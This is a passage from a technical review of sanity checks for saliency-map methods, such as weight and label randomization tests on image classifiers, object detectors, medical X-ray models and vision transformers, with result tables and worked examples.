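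The next task used small photographs from ten ImageNet classes, divided into two groups of five. Each image combined one photograph from each group, randomly positioned, for example an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the first group, so the network had to find the espresso and ignore the baboon. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached about 77% accuracy after further training on these images, compared with 20% for guessing. With both methods, its maps focused on the espresso. Maps from the pretrained network before this training, and from a ResNet-18 with random weights, covered both photographs.

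They judged all of these maps by eye, without computing similarity scores. That is enough to see which object a map highlights, but not to compare how strongly the two methods responded.

### Does this clear guided backpropagation?

The gradient passes because changing an object that the network ignores hardly changes the score. Guided backpropagation passes for a different reason. Nie and colleagues showed that its map contains whatever gets through the network's filters. Both objects get through in a random network, but mostly the shape gets through in a network trained only to recognize shapes, because units that respond to digits are of little use for that task.

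This reason does not apply when one network has to recognize both objects. In the invented example below, the digit and the shape are each a single input with value 1, and four ReLU units feed each output. The output weights are $(3,-1,3,-3)$ for the digit and $(3,-3,3,-1)$ for the shape. In the separate networks, all four units respond only to the relevant object. In the shared network, the first two units respond to the digit and the last two to the shape. These input weights are all 1. The random network's units weight the digit and the shape by $(1,2)$, $(2,1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$, and its output weights are $(1,1,-1,-1)$. Each map lists the digit first.

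| Network | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, digit output | (2, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Separate, shape output | (0, 2) | (0, 6) |
| Shared, digit output | (2, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Shared, shape output | (0, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Random | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |

With separate networks, guided backpropagation passes, as Yona and Greenfeld found. With the shared network, it returns the same map for both outputs and for the random network. The gradient is correct in these cases because the negative output weights cancel the positive ones for the irrelevant object, but guided backpropagation removes the negative weights.

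Yona and Greenfeld trained separate networks and compared them with fully random ones, so they did not test two outputs that share one network. Their result therefore doesn't answer the main criticism of the method, that its maps barely depend on the layers that separate the classes. A direct test would train one network with a digit output and a shape output and compare the maps for the two outputs.

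The revised criterion is also easier to meet, because a visible change on a single task is enough. Yona and Greenfeld concede that it may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods, and suggest using engineered tasks to compare methods for a particular purpose. That suggestion seems the more valuable part of their work, because these images show whether a map highlights the right object, while the original tests can show only that the map changed. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object here, which is some evidence that it can reveal what a specialized network has learned to ignore.

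### Class scores and box coordinates

An object detector finds several objects in an image and outputs a class and a box for each. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues adapted the tests by treating each output number separately. For one detected person, they computed a map for the class score and another for each of the four box coordinates, such as the position of the left edge.

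The object detector experiments used three models trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labeled boxes. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, first proposing regions and then classifying them, while SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0 work in one. The attribution methods were guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. The weight test randomized more and more layers until the whole detector was random.

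Besides computing SSIM for the class maps, they rated the fully randomized detector's maps by eye on 15 sampled detections. A map gained a point on each of six criteria or lost one:

- It does not look like the output of an edge detector.
- It does not highlight only the object in question.
- It highlights more than one object.
- Its texture differs from that of the trained detector's map.
- It has no artifacts such as checkerboard patterns.
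- Its range of values has changed.

One extra point for meeting at least one criterion made the maximum 7.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | With SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | With SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation depends more on the detector than on the method. But guided backpropagation was effectively a different method on EfficientDet-D0. As they point out, that detector has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation behaved like the plain gradient. Its score of 7 there is a good result for the gradient, but isn't evidence about the effect of deleting negative signals.

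On SSD512, all four methods lost points because the randomized maps sharply outlined parts of the image, as an edge detector would. On Faster R-CNN, the maps had a checkerboard pattern that remained after full randomization. With guided backpropagation, the checkerboard shifted across the image, but SSIM stayed high because the pattern was the same. This similarity seems to come from the detector's structure, since no trained weights were left.

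The paper is inconsistent about which combinations passed. All methods pass according to its discussion of the weight test, but Faster R-CNN fails according to the figure captions. According to the conclusion, EfficientDet-D0 is the only detector that passes both the weight and label tests. The label test used only an SSD detector, so it can't support that claim. On the ratings, EfficientDet-D0 passed clearly with all four methods, Faster R-CNN failed with both versions of guided backpropagation, and the other six combinations were in between.

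For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained the SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris, with random class labels and noise added to the box coordinates, until it reached a precision score of 80% on its training images. All four methods produced different maps for this detector than for one trained on the true labels. For some objects, though, only the maps' texture and intensity differed, so they recommend checking each class separately.

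### Chest X-rays and the choice of threshold

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran cascading randomization on Inception v3 networks trained to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or pneumonia. They tested eight methods, including smooth integrated gradients, which applies SmoothGrad to integrated gradients, and XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions. Julius Adebayo, first author of the 2018 paper, was a coauthor.

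Unlike most studies, this one set an explicit threshold for passing. For each method, the threshold was the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. A method passed if the SSIM between its original map and the map after randomizing all layers was below that threshold. Each cell below gives the SSIM after randomization, the threshold and the verdict.

| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
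|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250, 0.239, fail | 0.173, 0.200, pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565, 0.314, fail | 0.253, 0.315, pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306, 0.239, fail | 0.230, 0.212, fail |
| Smooth integrated gradients | 0.567, 0.501, fail | 0.324, 0.600, pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430, 0.435, pass | 0.369, 0.542, pass |
| XRAI | 0.814, 0.631, fail | 0.723, 0.646, fail |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355, 0.359, pass | 0.234, 0.299, pass |
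| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409, 0.627, pass | 0.494, 0.564, pass |

On the pneumothorax data, guided backpropagation passed by 0.004 and the gradient failed by 0.011, the reverse of their 2018 verdicts. With only 50 pairs, the thresholds are uncertain by roughly 0.01, so either verdict could have gone the other way. Guided backpropagation stayed above its threshold until the last step of the cascade, so it passed only because the final verdict used a completely random network. This is consistent with its known insensitivity to the upper layers.

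Setting a separate threshold for each method is an improvement because it allows for how noisy or smooth that method's maps usually are. But the threshold also depends on how much the images resemble one another. Chest X-rays show lungs and ribs in nearly the same places, which can make two patients' maps alike and raise the threshold. The same method might have a lower, and therefore stricter, threshold on varied photographs.

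The similarity score also matters. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), an earlier short paper, tested five of these methods on the pneumonia data using rank correlation and the overlap between the maps and boxes drawn around the disease. Only Grad-CAM changed strongly under weight randomization, yet the gradient and smooth integrated gradients later passed on the same dataset when scored with SSIM. The short paper used a different trained network, so the score may not explain the whole difference.

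Two reports on X-rays of arms and hands disagree even more. *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2023) followed the chest X-ray framework and found that the gradient, integrated gradients and smooth integrated gradients passed. The journal version, *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024), lists Grad-CAM, the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and XRAI as passing. Four of the six verdicts changed although the image collection and the methods were the same, which makes them a poor basis for choosing a method for clinical use.

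### Medical tests on more than one network

Arun and colleagues randomized only Inception v3. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023), Sigut, Fumero and colleagues tested nine methods on VGG19, ResNet50, Inception v3 and Xception networks that diagnose glaucoma. They randomized all weights at once. They calculated the share of each map's brightest pixels that fell in each of six sectors of the optic disc and in the background, instead of comparing maps pixel by pixel.

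All nine methods passed the weight test on all four networks, with rank correlations between about −0.25 and 0.25. In the label test, which changed half of the labels, guided backpropagation and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM that weights features by masking the image instead of using gradients) had median correlations near or above 0.5 on ResNet50 and Xception. Of the two, only guided backpropagation reached 0.75, in some cases. Sigut and colleagues dropped both methods.

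Guided backpropagation did worse in the label test than in the weight test, the reverse of the 2018 result. This is probably because these networks started from ImageNet weights. Full randomization destroys the filters learned from ImageNet, while retraining on wrong labels may leave many of them nearly intact. A map that depends mainly on these filters would then change in the weight test but stay similar in the label test. The sector scores also ignore fine texture, where guided backpropagation maps from trained and random networks can be most alike.

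Grad-CAM's results are more consistent across networks. In *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* (2026), the SSIM of its maps fell during cascading randomization on VGG-19, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2. Valerio and Ticona (2026) obtained a similar result with better controls in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*. They placed a small linear classifier on each of six fixed pretrained networks, three convolutional and three vision transformers, and compared the maps by correlation.

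The upper reference was the correlation between maps from two halves of a set of 25 trained classifiers, which ranged from 0.95 to 0.98. The lower reference used the map of a different image from the same class. Randomizing the linear classifier reduced the correlation to between 0.03 and 0.19 on all six networks. These maps came from Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks and from a product of gradients and activations on the transformers. When cascading randomization covered all of EfficientNetV2-M, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM returned an empty map for 8 of 12 images, so the correlation was undefined for those images.

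On the transformers, Valerio and Ticona also tried LeGrad, a method that combines gradients from the attention maps of several layers. When only the last block was randomized, its maps still correlated with the originals at 0.94 to 0.96, even though the predicted class had changed for 4 to 8 of the 12 images, depending on the network. The correlation dropped to about zero only after the full cascade. LeGrad would therefore have passed a test that used only complete randomization, as guided backpropagation did in the chest X-ray study.

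Valerio and Ticona don't interpret the passing maps as evidence that the networks found the disease. A simple classifier given each photograph as a grid of 16 colored blocks recognized 65% of the foot-and-mouth cases, although no blister is visible at that resolution. If a network uses the same shortcut, a faithful map would highlight the setting of the photograph and still pass the randomization test.

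## One test on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer

Sanity checks on different architectures usually also differ in their images, similarity scores and software. *Playing the network backward* avoids most of these differences by running the same weight randomization test on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with the same 565 ImageNet photographs. After randomization, plain gradient maps were almost unrelated to the originals on VGG-16 and the transformer, and kept a little more of their structure on ResNet-50. Maps from integrated gradients and most versions of LRP still moderately resembled the originals on all three networks. The transformer results are less certain, because about a quarter of the weights in each of its blocks apparently stayed trained.

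The test randomizes the convolutional and linear layers in turn, from the output to the input, drawing new weights from a normal distribution scaled to the size of each layer. The published similarities were measured after all of these layers had been randomized. They use the absolute rank correlation and the histogram score, and leave out SSIM because of the criticisms by Binder and colleagues. For each method with adjustable settings, the test uses the setting that best located the labeled objects in 50 separate images, which isn't always the default.

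Reporting only the endpoint makes the test easier to pass for methods that ignore the upper layers, as happened with guided backpropagation on the chest X-rays. Low similarity at the endpoint shows that a map depends on some of the weights, but not necessarily on the ones that separate the classes.

### How attribution methods pass through attention

In a transformer block, linear projections turn each token into a query, a key and a value. Let $q_t$ be the query of token $t$, let $k_s$ and $v_s$ be the key and value of token $s$, and let $d$ be the length of these vectors. Attention then computes

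$$Z_{ts}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt d},\qquad A_{ts}=\frac{e^{Z_{ts}}}{\sum_r e^{Z_{tr}}},\qquad o_t=\sum_s A_{ts}\,v_s .$$

ViT-B/16 cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and adds a class token that belongs to no patch. The classifier uses only the class token, so information from the patches has to reach that token through attention. The middle step of attention is the softmax, which makes the attention weights $A_{ts}$ positive and makes them add up to 1 for each token $t$. Each block also applies layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation.

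LRP's basic rules assume that each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, and layer normalization divides by another quantity that depends on the image. As a result, LRP's relevance scores no longer add up to the class score.

One way around this is to hold the attention weights and normalization statistics fixed at their values for the given image. The attention output is then a weighted sum of the values $v_s$, to which the usual LRP rules apply. The resulting map shows which tokens supplied the content that the network passed on, but not why the network attended to them. *Playing the network backward* adapts the alpha-beta rule in this way.

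AttnLRP also sends relevance through the attention weights. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, describe the version for ViT-B/16. It gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights, and then passes the second half through the softmax with a first-order Taylor expansion. Inserting the derivative of the softmax simplifies their formula to

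$$R_{Z_{ts}} = Z_{ts}\Big(R_{A_{ts}}-A_{ts}\sum_r R_{A_{tr}}\Big).$$

The relevance of $Z_{ts}$ then splits equally between the query and the key.

Suppose a token attends to two others with $Z=(\ln 3,\,0)$, which gives attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 4 and −4, the output is $3-1=2$. With attention held fixed, the two values receive relevances of 3 and −1. AttnLRP gives 1.5 and −0.5 to the values and the same amounts to the attention weights. The formula then assigns $1.099\times(1.5-0.75)\approx 0.82$ to the first $Z$ and nothing to the second, because that $Z$ is zero. The softmax step therefore loses about 0.18 of the original 2.

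Attention rollout uses only the attention weights. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the skip connection, and multiplies the results across layers. Its formula doesn't include the class or the classifier's weights, so randomizing the last layer cannot change the map. Rollout therefore always fails the first step of a top-down cascade.

The test also covers three other methods designed for transformers. TIBAV and GAE combine the attention matrices with signals backpropagated from the class score. DAVE holds the attention fixed, averages the resulting gradient over altered copies of the image and multiplies that average by the input.

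### The similarities at full randomization

Each cell gives the absolute rank correlation first and the histogram score second. The LRP gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, and the alpha-beta rule uses $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM are variants of Grad-CAM that weight individual locations differently.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
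| Gradient | 0.013, 0.009 | 0.148, 0.134 | −0.003, 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084, 0.101 | 0.233, 0.214 | 0.010, 0.038 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207, 0.348 | 0.277, 0.424 | 0.272, 0.362 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.216, 0.340 | 0.224, 0.351 | not run |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.341, 0.457 | 0.250, 0.393 | 0.165, 0.300 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.092, 0.370 | 0.254, 0.130 | 0.027, 0.234 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 0.299, 0.535 | 0.217, 0.344 | 0.454, 0.469 |
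| Grad-CAM | −0.007, 0.069 | 0.020, 0.072 | not run |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.180, 0.129 | −0.502, 0.151 | not run |
| LayerCAM | −0.011, 0.052 | 0.266, 0.145 | not run |
| LIME | 0.257, 0.864 | constant map | 0.248, 0.861 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075, 0.868 | constant map | 0.131, 0.867 |
| DAVE | – | – | 0.178, 0.323 |
| AttnLRP | – | – | 0.124, 0.176 |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.120, 0.153 |
| GAE | – | – | −0.009, 0.130 |
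| TIBAV | – | – | −0.175, 0.150 |

Most of the methods that multiply by the input are in the middle of the table. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, epsilon-rule LRP and DAVE have rank correlations between about 0.17 and 0.34 and histogram scores between 0.30 and 0.46. The gradient and SmoothGrad don't multiply by the input, and they score much lower on VGG-16 and the transformer. A shared image factor would produce this pattern, since the rank correlation ignores signs.

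The test doesn't control for the image's own effect on the correlation, as Sundararajan and Taly did by multiplying images by random vectors. The correlation of 0.27 for integrated gradients could be entirely due to the image.

Whether LRP's gamma rule or integrated gradients looks more sensitive depends on the score and the network. On VGG-16, the gamma rule looks much more sensitive by rank correlation (0.092 against 0.207) but slightly less sensitive by histogram score (0.370 against 0.348). On ResNet-50, the gamma rule's histogram score drops to 0.130, which makes it the more sensitive of the two by that score. These numbers don't show which method responds more to the weights in general.

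Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 has a rank correlation of −0.502 between its maps for the trained and random networks. Unrelated maps should have a correlation near zero, so a negative value isn't a stronger pass than zero. It means that regions that are bright for the trained network tend to be dark for the random one, and the maps still share a layout.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP have by far the highest histogram scores on VGG-16 and the transformer, although neither uses the network's internals. Both divide the image into about 80 regions of similar color, called superpixels, then cover different combinations of them and record how the class score changes. LIME fits a simple model to these changes, and KernelSHAP uses a weighting that approximates Shapley values, which divide credit among the players of a cooperative game.

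The program finds the superpixels from the image before it runs the network, so randomizing the weights changes each superpixel's value but not its outline. If two neighboring superpixels have the values 0.9 and 0.1 for the trained network and 0.2 and 0.7 for the random one, both maps have an edge in the same place and at the same angle. The histogram score measures these edges, so it stays around 0.86. The rank correlation depends on the values and is much lower, at 0.25 for LIME and about 0.1 for KernelSHAP.

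For these two methods, the histogram score mostly reflects the segmentation program. Ranking the 80 region values and ignoring the pixels would give a fairer comparison.

On ResNet-50, both methods produced constant maps after full randomization, because covering superpixels no longer changed the network's output. The test counts a constant map as having zero similarity. Since covering whole regions had no measurable effect, the random network's gradients are probably tiny too. Rank correlation ignores magnitude, so some of the higher values in the rest of the ResNet-50 column may come from the ordering of numbers too small to affect the prediction.

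Batch normalization is a plausible cause, because it kept its trained values. It shifts and scales each feature of ResNet-50 using averages stored during training. Those averages don't suit random filters, so they could outweigh the signal from the image. Standard VGG-16 has no batch normalization, and its random version still responded to the superpixels.

### What stayed trained in the transformer

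In ViT-B/16, the test kept the trained values of the layer normalization, the position embeddings (which tell the network where each patch belongs), the class token and the projection that produces the queries, keys and values. It probably skipped the projection because it searched for ordinary linear layers, and the software library stores the query, key and value projections as one packed parameter instead.

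The trained projection, which produces the queries, keys and values, contains a quarter of each block's weights. If tokens have $d$ entries, each block has $3d^2$ weights for this projection, $d^2$ for the output of the attention step and $8d^2$ for the small network that follows.

These leftovers can preserve part of the attention pattern. In the first block, the class token's input $c$ is entirely trained, and the input of patch $s$ is the sum of a random part $u_s$, computed from the pixels, and a trained position embedding $p_s$. Leaving normalization and the factor $1/\sqrt d$ aside, the class token attends to the patch according to

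$$Z_s = c^{T}W_Q^{T}W_K\,u_s + c^{T}W_Q^{T}W_K\,p_s ,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the queries and keys. Randomization changes the first term but not the second.

Suppose three patches have position terms of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose also that their pixel terms are 0, 0.5 and 1 in the trained network and 0.5, 0 and −0.5 in the random one, which rank the patches in opposite orders. The attention weights are then about (0.51, 0.31, 0.19) in the trained network and (0.79, 0.18, 0.04) in the random one. The patches have the same order in both networks because the position terms outweigh the pixel terms. Skip connections carry the position embeddings to the later blocks, where they can have a similar but weaker effect.

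It is unclear how strong the effect is in the real network. Attention rollout should be the method most affected, yet its rank correlation was only 0.120. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the query, key and value projection stays trained. Its description of the test says these weights do, but a later analysis of individual images says the cascade for the maps randomizes them in the last block. If the second description is right, less than a quarter of the weights stayed trained.

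Leaving some trained weights in place usually makes two maps more alike. The gradient, SmoothGrad and GAE had rank correlations within 0.01 of zero even though part of the network was unchanged, and randomizing the rest would be unlikely to raise them. The alpha-beta rule's high correlation, 0.454, is harder to interpret, because randomizing the projection as well might lower it. A useful control would be to compare the maps of two independently randomized copies of the transformer, as *GNN-VIEW* did for a weather network.

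### Why the alpha-beta rule keeps so much of its map

The alpha-beta rule had the highest rank correlation of all methods on the transformer, well above its 0.299 on VGG-16 and 0.217 on ResNet-50. The trained projection may contribute to this, but the patch size is another possible explanation.

The transformer's first layer multiplies all pixels of a patch by random weights to produce each entry of the token. A random weight is positive or negative with equal probability, so the expected size of pixel $i$'s contribution is proportional to $|x_i|$ for both signs. Since $\alpha-\beta=1$, the pixel's average share of the relevance $R_j$ of a token entry $j$ is roughly

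$$\frac{|x_i|}{\sum_k |x_k|}\,R_j ,$$

where the sum runs over the pixels of the patch. ViT-B/16 has 768 entries per token, so the random variation between them partly averages out. What comes back is a picture of the patch itself, multiplied by the patch's total relevance. Trained weights are less regular, but each contribution still contains the factor $x_i$, so the two maps resemble each other.

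VGG-16 uses the same rule, but its first filters cover only 3 by 3 pixels. Neighboring pixels usually have similar values, so the shares within that area are nearly equal and less of the image appears in the map. The epsilon rule divides by sums in which positive and negative contributions cancel, which adds noise to the pixel shares and would explain its lower similarity on the transformer. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. One test would be to average the maps over each patch before comparing them, which should lower the alpha-beta rule's similarity if the pixels within patches are responsible.

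### Noise and occlusion on the same transformer

A low similarity may also come from noise, so each map's stability matters too. *Playing the network backward* measured it by adding small random noise to the image 50 times and taking the largest change in the map, relative to the map's size. It also ran an occlusion test, which removes the highest-scored pixels first and averages the class score over the first 20% of the removal steps. Lower is better in both columns on the right.

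| Method on ViT-B/16 | Rank correlation after randomization | Largest change under noise | Class score under occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.003 | 1.290 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.010 | 0.597 | 7.02 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.027 | 0.300 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.124 | 0.456 | 6.43 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 0.454 | 0.166 | 6.97 |
| Sharpened alpha-beta rule | 0.450 | 0.729 | 7.48 |
| GAE | −0.009 | 0.525 | 7.62 |
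| TIBAV | −0.175 | 1.062 | 7.60 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.131 | 0.897 | 7.50 |

The gradient map can change by more than its own magnitude when the image changes slightly. The near-zero similarity between gradient maps before and after randomization is therefore weak evidence that the method responds to the weights. The alpha-beta rule, by contrast, has the most stable map and the highest similarity.

Noise doesn't explain every value in the column. The gamma rule has the second most stable maps in the table, yet after randomization they had almost no rank correlation with the originals. Its low similarity is therefore much more convincing than the gradient's. The sharpened alpha-beta rule that the paper introduces, which concentrates relevance on the strongest contributions, is more than four times as unstable as the ordinary version but has almost exactly the same similarity.

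Among the methods in the table, the gamma rule and AttnLRP have the best combined results. Occluding the regions they rank highest lowers the class score fastest, and their maps change considerably under randomization. The gradient's maps change most reliably under randomization, but the gradient does worst under occlusion. The sharpened alpha-beta rule placed 71% of its attribution inside the outlines of the labeled objects, more than any other method, although its maps were among the least changed by randomization. This suggests that a map can locate an object well while depending heavily on the image rather than on the network's learned weights.

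### Comparing the backward calculations

*Playing the network backward* mainly aims to compare the calculations behind two maps as well as the maps themselves. It describes the backward pass as a random walk from the class score to the pixels. For the gradient, the walk moves from a unit to one below it with probability proportional to the absolute weight between them, and stops early if it reaches an inactive unit. For the alpha-beta rule, the walk chooses between positive and negative contributions with equal probability, then picks a unit with probability proportional to its contribution. The paper proves that a suitably weighted count of the walks reaching each pixel recovers the ordinary map, provided that walks that picked up a negative sign on the way are subtracted.

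The distance between two networks depends on how much the probabilities of their walks overlap. If $P(\zeta)$ and $Q(\zeta)$ are the probabilities of the route $\zeta$ in the two networks, the Hellinger distance is

$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_\zeta\sqrt{P(\zeta)\,Q(\zeta)}} .$$

It is 0 if all routes are equally likely in both networks and 1 if the networks have no route in common.

The distance can reflect a change that is not visible in the map. For example, suppose two pixels can each be reached through two units, A and B.

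| Route | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Through A to pixel 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Through B to pixel 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Through A to pixel 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Through B to pixel 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In both networks, each pixel receives half the walks, so maps based on these totals are identical. The overlap is $4\times\sqrt{0.4\times0.1}=0.8$, and the distance is $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.45$.

In the cascade, the distance between the trained and the partly random network rose at the first randomized layer and soon levelled off. The level was close to the distance between two independently randomized networks, which the paper estimated from 500 pairs per architecture:

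| Network | Gradient walk | Alpha-beta walk |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.939 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.938 | 0.973 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.958 | 0.956 |

Most of these values stay below 1 because walks in two random networks sometimes stop early at the same inactive unit. Counting only the walks that reach the input raises all the values to about 1.

The distance thus separates trained from random networks even for the alpha-beta rule on the transformer, where trained and random networks produce similar-looking maps. It also measures something different from the similarity of the maps for individual images. Partway through the cascade, the correlation between distance and map similarity across the 565 images stayed between -0.19 and 0.19. The images whose gradient maps changed most were also not generally the ones whose alpha-beta maps changed most.

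Even so, the paper accepts that such a map remains unsuitable for finding faults in a model, since a user sees only the map and not the routes. The large distances are also unsurprising, because the walks almost always take different routes when the weights are random. For networks with ReLUs, the paper proves under some assumptions that the expected overlap of the routes reaching the input shrinks by at least a constant factor with each randomized layer.

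The distance has two practical weaknesses as a test. First, it can be large even without randomization. For the alpha-beta walk on VGG-16, the distance between two photographs of the same class was already 1.000 in the same trained network, so a value of 1 after randomization is uninformative there. The gradient walk does better, with distances of 0.513 for such pairs on VGG-16 and 0.422 on the transformer. Second, the distance does not depend on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which affect how much each route counts but not how likely it is. It would therefore be the same for the z-plus rule and the (5, 4) setting, although their maps behave very differently under randomization.

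### Grad-CAM and the choice of layer

*Playing the network backward* ran Grad-CAM only on the two convolutional networks, where the maps changed almost completely under randomization. A transformer has no last convolutional layer for Grad-CAM to use, so the user has to pick a layer and rearrange its patch tokens into a grid.

For the vision transformer, Nishankar and colleagues use the layer normalization at the start of the last block, before the patches pass their information to the class token for the last time. The output of the last block doesn't work on a standard vision transformer because the classifier reads only the class token there. Changing a patch token has no effect on the score, so the gradient with respect to that token is zero.

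*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) uses a layer normalization after the last attention step. If the classifier reads only the class token, the patch tokens have zero gradients there too. Any feature weights would then have to come from the class token, and it is unclear why those weights should apply to the patches.

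The results for locating objects fit this concern. On pet photographs, Cedro and Chlebus selected the brightest pixels in each attribution map, as many as the animal's outline contains, and measured what share fell inside the outline. The share was 31% for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 and about 30% for a random map. Nishankar and colleagues found that 56% of Grad-CAM's attribution on ViT-B/16 was inside the object, compared with 18% for a random map. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the layer may not be the only reason their results differ.

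Software also matters. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much Grad-CAM's map on ViT-B/16 changes when the image changes slightly, and got 1.94 with one program and 0.27 with another. They attribute the difference to the program and the choice of layer, although they describe both versions as using the same layer. With the first program, a large change after randomization would be little evidence that the map depends on the model's learned weights.

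Grad-CAM++ is even more fragile because it divides by a sum of higher derivatives, which can come close to zero when every token influences every other. Its average change under noise was 17.2 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.19 on ResNet-50. On MaxViT, a transformer that also mixes information across the whole image, it returned a constant map for 78 of 100 images. Grad-CAM++ would pass a randomization test on these networks only because it is unstable.

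### Ten random layers in ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16

Cedro and Chlebus also ran a weight test on ViT-B/16, the larger ViT-L/16, and several ResNets and DenseNets. They re-initialized ten randomly selected layers and calculated one minus the absolute correlation between the attribution maps before and after. They ran each test on 32 pet photographs and repeated it with three random seeds. The five methods were the gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP (a relative of integrated gradients that uses random baselines) and feature permutation, which swaps patches between images and measures how the model's performance changes.

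The maps generally changed a lot on both transformers, so all five methods pass in the loose sense that their maps depend on the weights. For four methods, the change was larger on ViT-B/16 than on ViT-L/16, while for integrated gradients it was about the same. This may be because ViT-L/16 has twice as many blocks, so ten layers are a smaller part of it. But the convolutional networks don't fit that explanation. Maps from ResNet-101 changed more than those from ResNet-18 for every method except Grad-CAM, although ten layers are more than half of ResNet-18 and only a tenth of ResNet-101. Noisier gradients in deeper networks could partly explain this.

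A random selection may also miss the classifier, whose weights matter most for telling classes apart. Taking the absolute value of the correlation treats a map with all its signs reversed as unchanged, which is wrong for integrated gradients. Both transformers had been pretrained on ImageNet, while most of the convolutional networks had not, and Cedro and Chlebus found that pretraining itself made maps depend more on the weights. Their comparison therefore can't show whether the transformer architecture itself makes attribution maps more sensitive to the weights.

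### Other transformer designs

In both ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, every token can attend to every other. Many newer vision transformers restrict attention to local windows, combine it with convolutions or replace the softmax with a linear formula that needs less computation. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformers, most of which use these newer designs. Their benchmark covers occlusion, object localization, stability under noise, map concentration and computing time, but not weight or label randomization.

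Its results give reasons to expect different verdicts on these networks. When the methods were ranked by how well they locate objects, the rankings on two networks had an average correlation of only 0.35. Grad-CAM worked on most of the transformers but often missed the object on EfficientViT, which uses linear attention. On the larger EfficientViT, only 27% of Grad-CAM's attribution was inside the object's outline, compared with 18% for a random map.

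AttnLRP's published rules cover ordinary softmax attention, and the available software has no corresponding rules for windowed, pooled or linear attention. So Nishankar and colleagues could run it properly on only one of their seven transformers, ViT-B/16. Anyone who applies it to the others has to choose new rules first, and that choice can change the result. On ViT-B/16, the rank correlation ranges from 0.03 to 0.45 across the alpha-beta, gamma and epsilon rules.
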